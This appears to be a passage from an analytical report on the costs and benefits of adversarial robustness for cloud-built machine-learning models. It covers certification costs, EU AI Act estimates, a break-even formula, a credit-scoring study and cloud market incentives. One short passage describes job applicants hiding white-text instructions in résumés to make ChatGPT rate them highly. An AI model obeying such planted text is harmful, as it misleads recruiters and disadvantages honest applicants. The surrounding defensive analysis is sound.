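The software needs many copies because p has to allow for chance results. If 100 copies all give the same answer, p is only 93% at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.9.

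*RRISE* (2026) notes that earlier work used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet picture, and that certifying 50,000 pictures took over 1,500 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is over $6,000. With the 2,000 copies that newer experiments use, it would be about $120. The number is similar for text, where *AdaptDel* (2025) runs the model 5,000 times per input, 1,000 to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it.

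A firm can run AutoAttack once per version of a model, but a certificate covers only one input, so a firm that relies on certificates has to pay for one with every prediction. Certifying a million pictures by randomised smoothing, with 2,000 noisy copies of each picture, would take about 600 GPU-hours and cost $2,400, compared with $1.20 for running the model once on each. In one experiment with 2,000 copies, the method certified 70% of pictures at a radius of 0.14. Paying people to check the other 30% of the firm's million pictures, at ten seconds each, would add about $17,000.

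That experiment comes from *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), which proposes a weaker certificate that needs less computation. The method replaces most of the copies with a simple rule, such as accepting a prediction when the model's confidence is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using a small set of unlabelled examples so that, on average, the rule wrongly accepts at most 5% of inputs. This cuts the number of runs from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 choose the label, but lowers the share of certified pictures from 70% to 56%. A slower version, which uses the full certificate whenever the rule rejects an input, certifies 72% with an average of 829 runs.

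The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that it need not hold for each class or group. A lender's wrong approvals could therefore go mostly to self-employed applicants. The limit also assumes that, before any tampering, new inputs come from the same population as the examples used to set the threshold, so it could fail if the mix of applicants changes.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that existing ways of speeding up smoothing rely on models trained with added noise, so a customer who wants a certificate would usually have to retrain the model that a cloud service returns. The certified changes can also be tiny. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, a certified radius of 0.14 covers changing about 20 of the 150,528 colour values by the usual budget of 8 out of 255, while an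 AutoAttack test with that budget lets the attacker change all of them. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### How the choice of test changes the verdict

An expensive test can still miss the most effective attack. Talluri's Auto-ART, a free software package, runs several kinds of attack and reports the worst result as well as the average. Talluri tried it on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Nine had robust accuracies between 60% and 71%, and the tenth had 43%.

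The leaderboard limits the change to each pixel value separately. Auto-ART also runs attacks with a limit on the combined size of the changes, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than on the leaderboard's kind of test when averaged over the different limits, and 23.5 points lower under the worst limit for each model. If a buyer required 50% robust accuracy, nine of the ten models would pass on the leaderboard's figures, but none would pass if each lost 23.5 points.

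The size of the gap is uncertain. Talluri's abstract gives the difference between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the results section gives it as 11.2. The gap also depends on how large a change each test allows. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) found a similar problem when it used software to search for the best attack on each of 24 defences. For ten of them, the software found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. For the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically twice as fast.

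Auto-ART also includes a quick screening score, which compares how far apart a network places different classes with how widely it spreads examples of the same class. Computing the score takes 3 to 12 seconds and doesn't require an attack. It ranked the ten models in almost the same order as AutoAttack, with three pairs of neighbours swapped. A service could use such a score to choose which models to test fully. But approving a model on this score alone would be risky, because Talluri set its cut-offs using the same ten models and it may do less well on others.

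### What practitioners want in an audit

A robustness audit includes tests and must also establish whether the results support the firm's claims about its system. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew up 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 people to rate them. Of the ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

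| Requirement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Make audit tools compatible with existing systems | 88.3% |
| Check the quality of the test data | 87.5% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
| Reassess continuously or after a trigger | 83.6% |
| Stress-test the model | 81.3% |
| Keep the audit affordable, quick and scalable | 79.7% |
| Use training methods that improve robustness | 73.4% |
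| Decide whom to involve according to risk | 71.9% |

The item that includes adversarial training received the second-lowest score. Some respondents wanted to keep auditing separate from engineering, and others argued that using a defence does not show that it works. These objections may partly explain the lower score, but they also suggest that support for audits would not necessarily lead to support for robust training.

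Documentation alone takes substantial work. A report should give the claim, the methods, the evidence, the conditions of each test, unresolved problems and the limits of the conclusion. The firm should also log inputs, outputs, model versions and alerts so that someone can later reconstruct a failure. It has reason to reassess the system after retraining it, after changing how it is used, or when a new attack is discovered. One respondent warned against a full reassessment after every minor change, and another against overburdening low-risk systems.

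Two respondents pointed out that the list left out components from outside suppliers, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement, that auditors identify outside models, data and services and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. If a lender used a cloud service to choose and train its model, auditors would have to identify that service.

The survey is weak evidence of what experienced auditors think. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had done either. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 8% replied. Respondents also rated what an audit should include without having to choose what to pay for.

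### The 2021 estimate for the European Commission

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated the cost of the duties the European Commission was planning for its AI Act. Their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* is based on a hypothetical average AI system worth €170,000. The researchers listed the tasks that five groups of requirements would create, estimated the minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of outside services and extra staff, and checked their assumptions through a workshop and a questionnaire.

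The tasks take 343 hours a year and cost €10,977. Outside services, data and extra staff add €18,300, which brings the total to €29,277, or 17.2% of the system's value. Robustness and accuracy account for €10,733 of this, or 6.3% of the value:

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Work on accuracy | 20 | €643 |
| Work on robustness | 40 | €1,283 |
| Work on security | 19 | €608 |
| Outside security testing | | €5,000 |
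| One-twentieth of a data scientist's year | | €3,200 |
| Total | 79 | €10,733 |

The 40 hours for robustness have to cover seven tasks: learning the requirements, listing possible weaknesses and threats, describing the system's limits, testing it against adversarial examples, testing it for other flaws, consulting outside experts and running a controlled study in real conditions. That leaves an average of less than six hours per task, which is hard to believe for the controlled study.

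The amount for outside testing also looks low. The researchers quote €5,000 to €10,000 for a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the system. They also list 30 hours of other outside security work at €200 an hour. That comes to €6,000, although they write €5,000. Their total includes only €5,000 for the test and the other work combined. A firm that bought both would pay €11,000 to €16,000, which would raise its bill for robustness and accuracy to between €16,733 and €21,733.

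Adversarial training appears in the study only as a possible result of testing. The entry for tests against adversarial examples mentions retraining, changes to the algorithm and "robust learning", but the table has no line for computing or lost accuracy. Omitting computing makes little difference for a small image model, where the extra computing costs less than $60. The 11 to 12 points of accuracy that a ResNet-18 lost could matter much more, as could the price of data, for which the study allows €500 across all five groups of requirements.

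Repeated tests could also raise staff costs. If the lender retrained its model every month and spent the full 40 hours on robustness each time, it would pay about €15,400 a year instead of €1,283. If automation cut each of the 11 repeats to four hours, it would pay about €2,700.

The €10,733 cost is 6.3% of the value of a €170,000 system, but it would be 54% of the value of a €20,000 system. Firms that use automatic services to build cheap models would therefore pay a lot for testing relative to the model's value. They could share some of the work. If a cloud provider spent €1 million on test software and 10,000 customers used it, developing it would cost €100 per customer, although each customer would still have to choose which threats to test against and set its own pass marks.

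### The dispute over €31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law, used the study's percentage to make a much-quoted forecast. Its analyst Benjamin Mueller predicted in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that the law would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The €31 billion follows from the study's own tables. It is 17.2% of the €182 billion that the EU would invest in AI from 2021 to 2025 under the higher of the study's two forecasts. This calculation assumes that the strictest duties apply to every AI system and that no firm already does any of the required work.

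In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, objected to both assumptions. CEPS assumed that about 10% of systems would be high-risk, within the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. Mueller had counted more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk, but the draft law named particular uses within each sector. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, not every system a school might use.

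Under the 10% assumption, the five-year total falls to €3.1 billion. Subtracting the cost of work that firms already do brings it to about €2.4 billion, according to the study's yearly figures. By 2025, it also lowers the cost per system from €29,277 to €18,629, which is 11% of the system's value.

CEPS is right that the €31 billion figure is far higher than its own study supports, but the study's discount for work firms already do is weak. The researchers assumed that firms could avoid at most half of the cost, and ranked sectors by how intensively they use data. A firm can use a lot of data without ever testing its models by attacking them. CEPS reasonably gives accuracy as an example of something firms already check, but the cloud services described earlier check accuracy by default and robustness only on request, if at all. The discount for robustness should therefore probably be smaller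 than the average.

None of this changes what a firm pays if its system is high-risk, as credit scoring is under the Act. The lender cares about the cost of the work for one system, and both sides took that figure from the same study.

### Quality management

The other large disagreement concerns the quality-management system, a set of written procedures for how a firm designs, tests, monitors and corrects its products. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, which seems to be the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. He estimated that this would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million.

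Commission staff left quality management out of the impact assessment's main cost figure. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they argued that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures and that including the cost would be "misleading". That may be true of a bank or a maker of medical devices, but a start-up with one product could well have to pay for everything. The cost per system also falls as a firm has more systems. For a firm with ten, yearly maintenance of quality management costs €7,140 per system, less than the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy.

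In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending simplified quality-management rules from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission also warned that missing technical standards and guidance could significantly increase compliance costs, because firms would have to prepare without knowing exactly what the authorities expected.

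### Cost evidence since 2025

Newer estimates are higher, but they come mostly from industry. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, which argues for changes to the Act, cites the Commission's 2021 assessment for an initial cost of up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized firm. It raises this to €600,000 based on a March 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. The higher figure includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10% to 20% of managers' time.

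It is unclear how often a firm would have to pay these amounts. ERT counts certification as part of the initial cost, while The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which also takes industry's side, adds the same €200,000 and €100,000 to get an annual cost of €300,000. A firm that could assess its own system would avoid the certification fee. Neither breakdown separates the cost of robustness from the cost of the Act's other requirements.

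Official figures are no more specific about robustness. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the European Commission's proposed changes to digital law would save businesses up to €1.34 billion a year in administrative costs, but that total covers data, privacy and cybersecurity rules as well as the AI Act.

In an academic survey reported in *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), seven of 15 practitioners said they spent less than 10 hours a month working out which regulatory duties apply and checking that they meet them. These duties include data-protection law as well as the AI Act. The 2021 study's estimate of 343 hours a year, or about 29 a month, covers the AI Act alone. That estimate may be too high, but most of the organisations in the survey were still at an early stage of preparation and relied on manual checklists, so their hours could rise considerably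 once they start testing.

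## When robustness pays for the customer

A robust model pays for itself when the attacks it stops would have cost more than its lower accuracy does. Raff and colleagues, whose survey argues that most firms can manage without robust models, make this comparison with a short calculation. With realistic figures for images, robustness pays only if attacks are frequent or each one is very expensive. For loans, the accuracy loss looks much smaller, and a lender might benefit even if fewer than 1% of applications are manipulated.

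### The break-even calculation

Raff and colleagues use five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so its own accuracy is A − z.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error that an attacker caused.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean data. The average cost of errors per prediction is then:

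ordinary model: c_n (1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p (1 − A + z)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the robust model is cheaper when

c_a p (A − z) > c_n (1 − p) z

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z < pA. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, so the robust model can give up at most 0.95 points and must be at least 94.05% accurate. In 10,000 predictions, the ordinary model makes 495 errors on ordinary inputs and gets all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors, the same number as a robust model with 94.05% accuracy.

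Raff and colleagues' formula implies that robustness helps least when the ordinary model is least accurate, although they say it helps most then. If the ordinary model were only 60% accurate, the robust one could give up just 0.6 points of accuracy, because a robust version of a weak model would still get many of the attacked cases wrong.

### Robust models also fail under attack

The second assumption is too generous. Robust image models typically get far fewer attacked pictures right than clean ones. If R is the robust accuracy and D is the added cost of robustness per prediction, the condition becomes

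c_a p R > c_n (1 − p) z + D

If R is 50%, error costs are equal and there is no added cost, the robust model in the example would need to be 94.5% accurate instead of 94.05%.

Real models lose much more than half a point. With the fast training method LIET, the ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark had 80.7% clean and 50.0% robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, puts the same network at 93.0% after ordinary training, so z is 12.3 points. Leaving D aside, the smallest ratio of c_a to c_n at which robustness pays is

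(1 − p) z / (p R)

which is about 24 when 1% of predictions are attacks and 2.2 when 10% are. If both errors cost the same, about one prediction in five would have to be an attack.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models, in most cases ones with the same or a similar network. The last two columns below show the formula's results for the averages.

| Robust model | Accuracy given up (points) | Robust accuracy | Cost ratio needed at p = 1% | At p = 10% |
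|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET, CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 50.0% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Average, CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 53.4% | 14 | 1.3 |
| Average, ImageNet | 8.5 | 46.7% | 18 | 1.6 |
| Average, CIFAR-100 | 17.5 | 32.1% | 54 | 4.9 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 75.3% | 8 | 0.7 |

The ImageNet models had a smaller perturbation budget than the others. The last row uses the best ordinary model of any design because nobody has published the accuracy of an ordinary version of that row's exact network.

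A ratio of 24 is high but possible. Raff and colleagues give the example of a wrongly approved loan. An ordinary borrower may repay the money, or a court may order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad, so the two losses could differ by orders of magnitude. c_n is smaller still when the error is refusing a good customer. If the refusal costs a lender $500 in lost interest and a fraud costs $5,000, the ratio is 10, and with LIET's figures robustness would pay once 2.4% of predictions were attacks.

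### Spreading the added cost over many predictions

D has a part that shrinks with use and a part that does not:

D = F / N + v

F is the fixed cost of training and testing, N is the number of predictions before the customer has to pay it again, and v is any extra cost per prediction, such as the price of a certificate. LIET's extra $6 of training comes to 0.6 cents per prediction over 1,000 predictions and almost nothing over a million. CEPS's estimate of €10,733 a year for work on robustness and accuracy comes to €10.73 per prediction over 1,000 predictions and about €0.01 over a million.

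Suppose an ordinary error costs $1, a successful attack costs $50, and 1% of predictions are attacks. LIET's robust model saves 25 cents per prediction on attacks and loses 12 cents on ordinary errors. The customer recovers the $6 after 47 predictions and the staff costs after about 84,000, assuming a euro is worth a dollar. If a successful attack costs only $20, the robust model loses about 2 cents per prediction before any added cost. The loss grows with use, reaching $22,000 over a million predictions.

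### The lender's figures

Findings about image models may not apply to lending models. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a small neural network and a transformer using nearly 400,000 loans from the American platform Lending Club. They allowed attacks to change only what an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, debt ratio, card balances and the purpose of the loan. In their "mixed" training, one example in five was altered, using several kinds of attack.

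The table shows how many of the eventual defaulters the transformer flagged. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that flips a decision, and the random corruption pushes some values to their extremes.

| Applications | Ordinary training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 65.6% | 95.4% |
| Altered by DeepFool | 50.5% | 75.6% |
| Randomly corrupted | 73.9% | 72.8% |

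The 95.4% looks too good, since it means the model caught manipulators more often than honest defaulters. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifted the values by a fixed amount, and the model learned to recognise that shift. An applicant who told a smaller lie might not produce the same pattern, so the DeepFool row is the better guide.

Without robust training, the model still flagged at least half of the manipulated defaulters, so assuming that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds is too pessimistic here. If R₀ is the ordinary model's accuracy under attack, the benefit of robustness is c_a p (R − R₀). For DeepFool, R − R₀ is 25 points.

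A lender might receive 10,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 would end in default. If 100 of those 1,000 applicants manipulated their details (p = 1%), the ordinary transformer would approve 266 bad loans and the robust one 249. At a loss of $2,500 per bad loan, avoiding those 17 would save about $42,500 a year, roughly four times the €10,733 for staff and testing. With only ten manipulators, the robust model would approve about six more bad loans than the ordinary one, because it is slightly worse at spotting honest defaulters. The two models would approve the same number of bad loans at about 35 manipulators, or 0.35% of applications. This break-even point is rough because it depends on a difference of less than one percentage point between the models on unaltered applications. It also leaves out about 27 more good borrowers whom the robust model would approve.

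Mixed training raised the neural network's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.4%, but accuracy alone is misleading here because the gain came mainly from flagging fewer people. On the test data, the network missed about 670 more defaults and refused about 1,900 fewer good borrowers. That is an improvement only if a missed default costs less than 2.8 times as much as a wrongly refused borrower, which is unlikely for most lenders. A different cut-off would probably correct the balance between these errors, because the network ranked applicants almost as well as before.

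*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) also found no loss on clean data, but the benefit was much smaller. Adversarial training raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.743 on clean data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. Both studies make it likely that z is close to zero for credit data, but the size of R − R₀ remains very uncertain. The strongest attacks in the Lending Club study had full access to the model, which a dishonest broker would rarely have. PGD could change each value by a tenth of its column's range, which would be $25,000 for income if incomes in the data ran up to $250,000.

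### Cheaper protections

Raff and colleagues mainly argue that a firm can reduce p without changing the model. A check that stops a share s of attacks and costs k per prediction doesn't reduce accuracy, so it pays when c_a p s > k. If it stops half of all attacks, it protects as well as LIET's training did, without the 12-point loss of accuracy. It also weakens the case for adding robust training afterwards, because if p falls from 1% to 0.5%, the cost ratio at which LIET pays rises from 24 to 49.

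A firm can require a credit card or a security key before anyone uses the model, so that attackers cannot experiment freely. It can also add human-written rules, or retrain the model every quarter, since an attack developed on the old version may fail on the new one. If the lender had limited resubmissions, the broker would have had a harder time finding the $40,000 threshold through repeated tries.

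In an audit of predictions, staff pick some at random and check them carefully. This catches some attacks and, more importantly, puts an upper limit on p. If 300 checked applications contain no manipulation, the lender can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. At half an hour each and €32 an hour, those checks would cost €4,800. The limit holds only if the staff can recognise manipulation.

A firm can defend against poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example together with its label. Any later change to either makes the signature invalid. An attacker then has to tamper with the data before the firm signs it or get a job labelling it, and the firm can still go back to an older, clean version.

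Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend that lenders combine adversarial training with plausibility checks and verification against outside sources. Applicants gain little by misstating their income if the lender confirms it from tax records. Such checks slow down honest customers and take staff time, so k is not zero, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge.

Raff and colleagues applied their advice to eight publicised attacks. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. Registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face model. For the antivirus product Cylance, by contrast, they consider robust training one of the few workable defences. Researchers worked out which pieces of text its model trusted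 and pasted them into malware, and limiting access was hardly possible because anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* still recommends robust models, after a risk assessment, for governments and their suppliers, for targets where a successful attack pays very well, such as banks and other financial institutions, and for firms whose models other firms build on. The title therefore goes further than the paper's advice, and a lender who read the whole paper could reasonably decide to train a robust model.

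### How often attacks happen

Everything above depends on p, and few firms know theirs. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are no practical standards for reporting AI security incidents. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners, found that firms' defences depended on their exposure to threats or on how likely they thought they were to be targeted. A firm that underestimates p will therefore probably underinvest.

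Research on real attacks mostly supports Raff and colleagues. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics. In slides on this work, Apruzzese reports finding no incident in the AI Incident Database that was based on adversarial examples. The team then obtained data from a working detector of phishing websites, which had given uncertain results for 9,000 cases in a single month. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes one such case, in which 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped the image. These pages got past the model that compares images, but other parts of the system caught them.

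Simple attacks still cost money, and they count towards p. But the R in the formula comes from tests that make tiny changes to pixels, and a model trained against those may do no better against a cropped logo. Several layers of defence can also fail together. For *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) collected messages at five companies over ten months, all of which had passed every filter and been caught only by their recipients.

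Attackers also tend to know less than researchers assume. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six kinds of attack it studied were relevant in practice, but that outsiders often had limited access to models and training data. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If an ordinary image model withstands two-thirds of attacks, LIET's model could be at most 14 points more accurate under attack, because it is right on only 81% of unaltered pictures. At p = 1%, an adversarial error would have to cost about 89 times as much as an ordinary one for LIET's model to pay off.

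However, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. Some of the few actual figures for p come from hiring. A manager at the staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that its new AI system had found hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scanned, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1% of applications. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes an applicant who used white text to tell ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The recruiter noticed the instruction after turning all the text black. So p can be as high as 10%, and even then the best response can be a check that costs almost nothing.

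Model theft now looks more realistic than Raff and colleagues judged it to be. They reasoned that a thief could more easily build a model of their own. In February 2026, however, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying abilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and it suggests that a sign-up requirement may not stop a well-funded attacker. But a lender's credit model is a much less valuable target, and adversarial training does not prevent copying.

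The formula also treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to what works. A broker who finds a gap in a model will use it again and tell others, so p could go from almost zero to several percent within weeks. Robust training takes time to prepare, so a firm that waits for the first losses will keep losing money to attacks until the training is ready.

### Costs to other people, and changed data

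Customers count only their own losses when deciding whether robustness is worth paying for. Suppose an online marketplace uses an image model to find counterfeit medicines. An ordinary error costs it $1, a counterfeit that gets through costs it $10, and 1% of the pictures are attacks. With LIET's figures, robustness saves the marketplace 5 cents per picture but costs it 12 cents, so it keeps the ordinary model. If each counterfeit that gets through also does $40 of harm to buyers, robustness saves the marketplace and buyers together 25 cents per picture and would be worth having, but the marketplace still has no financial reason to pay for it.

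In lending, by contrast, a firm that counts only its own losses may accept too large a z. When a robust model wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the lender loses some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car needed for work. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that weak models can also hurt honest borrowers, because manipulation puts them at a disadvantage.

The formula also omits distribution shift, which adversarial training does little to address. In the Lending Club study, models trained on PGD or single-step attacks handled randomly corrupted applications about as well as ordinary models did.

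For many customers, shift will be a larger problem than attacks. The lender in the first example lost 9 points of accuracy when freelancers began to apply, with no attacker involved. If better data or a new cut-off recovered 3 of those points, it would save 0.03 × c_n per application. Stopping half of all attacks when p = 1% would save 0.005 × c_a. Even if robust training did not reduce accuracy, stopping those attacks would save the lender more only if an adversarial error cost more than six times as much as an ordinary one.

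## Why cloud providers have weak reasons to require robustness today

When a fragile model approves a doctored loan application, the lender loses money but the cloud provider still collects its fee. Robustness can therefore be worth its cost to the customer or the public while being worth little to the provider, which could require it. Buyers can't see robustness when they choose a service, contracts leave responsibility with the customer, much of the harm falls on other people, and few customers ask for more robust models.

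### What buyers can see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $3,000 to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $1,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $2,500, they withdraw, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $1,000. Buyers would have paid $2,500 for a good car if they could have recognised one.

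*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) argues that buyers have no good way to check a vendor's claim that its software is secure, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. The same could happen with robust models. Suppose a customer would pay $40 more for a model that really was robust, and robustness adds $25 to the provider's costs. If the customer thinks only one in four claims of robustness is true, it will pay only $10 more, and an honest provider loses $15 on every sale by making its model robust.

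Unlike Akerlof's used-car sellers, who know which cars are lemons, a cloud provider that never attacks its customers' models may know no more about their robustness than the customers do. Either side could find out, since a standard attack on a small image model costs a few dollars in computing. But the customer can run the attack only after building the model, and needs someone who knows how. Later failures don't show whether the model is robust either, because a loan that defaults after a year looks much the same whether the applicant lied or lost a job.

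Interviews suggest that buyers of AI products get little of this information. For *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026) interviewed six specialists at banks and consultancies about AI tools that track cyber threats. One complained that when a new tool arrives, nobody tells the team when the vendor last retrained it or how to measure its performance. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports 15 industry interviews. One participant could not assure clients that the firm's AI was secure, because the firm could not get that assurance from its vendors.

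The closest evidence on automated model building concerns fairness rather than robustness. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) tested eight AutoML tools on hiring data and found that they relied heavily on users to detect bias. Few gave visible warnings, and most showed final measurements without explaining what had caused a problem. The study did not test the three providers' cloud services, but it included two free tools they developed, Amazon's AutoGluon and Microsoft's FLAML. Users of such tools probably have to discover a model's fragility on their own too.

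### What the contracts promise

Amazon's standard customer agreement for AWS offers services "as is" and generally limits Amazon's liability to what the customer paid for the service in question over the previous 12 months. Google's and Microsoft's standard cloud terms contain similar limits. AWS's terms for its AI services also make customers responsible for decisions they base on the output.

The lender would pay about $3,600 to build the model for $30 and run an endpoint continuously for a year. In the earlier example with 100 dishonest applicants, a robust model would have saved it about $42,500 in a year. Even if the lender won a claim for that whole amount, the liability limit would reduce the payout to less than a tenth of it. The lender would also struggle to win, because the provider never promised a robust model. Whether such terms hold against an injured applicant, who never signed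 them, is a separate legal question.

Cloud providers promise a level of uptime and give customers credits when a service is unavailable for longer than the agreement allows. An endpoint that answers every request on time would meet that promise even if half its answers were wrong. Providers guarantee uptime rather than correct answers partly because uptime is easy to define and within their control. Robustness depends partly on the customer's data and how the customer uses the model, so a provider has a fair reason not to guarantee it. The provider could still guarantee that it has run a named test and reported the result.

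In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021), the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and the computer scientist Jatinder Singh argue that providers' terms give customers responsibility for matters that the providers largely control. They write mainly about ready-made models, such as those that recognise faces or transcribe speech, where the provider chooses the training data and the design. The argument is weaker for automated model building, where the customer supplies the data, but it still applies because the provider designs the search, sets the default metric and decides which tests the service leaves out.

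Anderson and Moore describe what can happen when the party that controls a system does not pay for its failures. American banks generally had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily blame the customer, and they became careless and suffered more fraud. The two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't reliably measure the size of its effect.

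Contract terms can change when enough customers object. Since 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have agreed to defend customers against certain copyright claims over the output of their generative AI services. Business customers were worried about these claims and could describe the risk clearly, but they have not pressed for anything comparable on robustness.

### Who bears the harm

The customer at least loses money when its own model fails, but it has less reason to prevent losses to other people, as in the earlier example of counterfeit medicines. Similarly, Anderson and Moore note that people will pay for software that stops a virus from wiping their own disk, but are much less willing to pay to stop their computer from attacking someone else's.

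If the lender's model wrongly refuses an honest freelancer, the cloud provider loses nothing unless the lender notices, blames the service and moves to another provider. The lender may not notice if it never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Some harm also comes from many customers using the same service. Pang and colleagues' results suggest that automatic search gives these customers' models similar weaknesses. If so, each customer would consider only the damage to its own business. Only the provider is in a position to see the common weakness, but under its standard terms it pays for very little of the total damage.

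### What customers ask for

For the best-known survey of demand, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to defending it against attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools. Ten organisations picked poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and only two picked adversarial examples.

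Ten of the organisations used machine learning as a service. One respondent expected the service provider to supply robust algorithms, and many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries had already withstood this kind of attack. That assumption may weaken demand more than a lack of interest does, because customers who think robustness is included have no reason to ask for it. Kumar and colleagues did not include start-ups in the sample or ask about distribution shift.

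Later surveys found more awareness but still little urgency. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), 13 of 15 interviewees mentioned a defence, but only eight mentioned one specific to machine learning. Of the 139 practitioners that Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 17.2% thought it likely that someone would attack their AI systems within a year, and about half thought it unlikely. Although 17.3% reported that someone had already got around one of their systems, only five people described an incident that the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. In one incident, workers who feared automation had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

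This low demand is partly rational. Raff and colleagues argue that most firms have cheaper defences, and the access figures in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* partly support this. Nearly half of its 271 respondents said that outsiders could not query their model. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access to both model and inputs that the strongest attacks need, although about 35% were open to attacks that need only queries. Almost half of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, so they relied on firms they did not control to be careful.

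Other firms may want protection but find it hard to act. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why defences were missing. Their organisations gave them little motivation or training, they could not judge the risk well enough to make decisions, and their companies prioritised other work. A team that cannot estimate its own risk is unlikely to require robustness from its suppliers.

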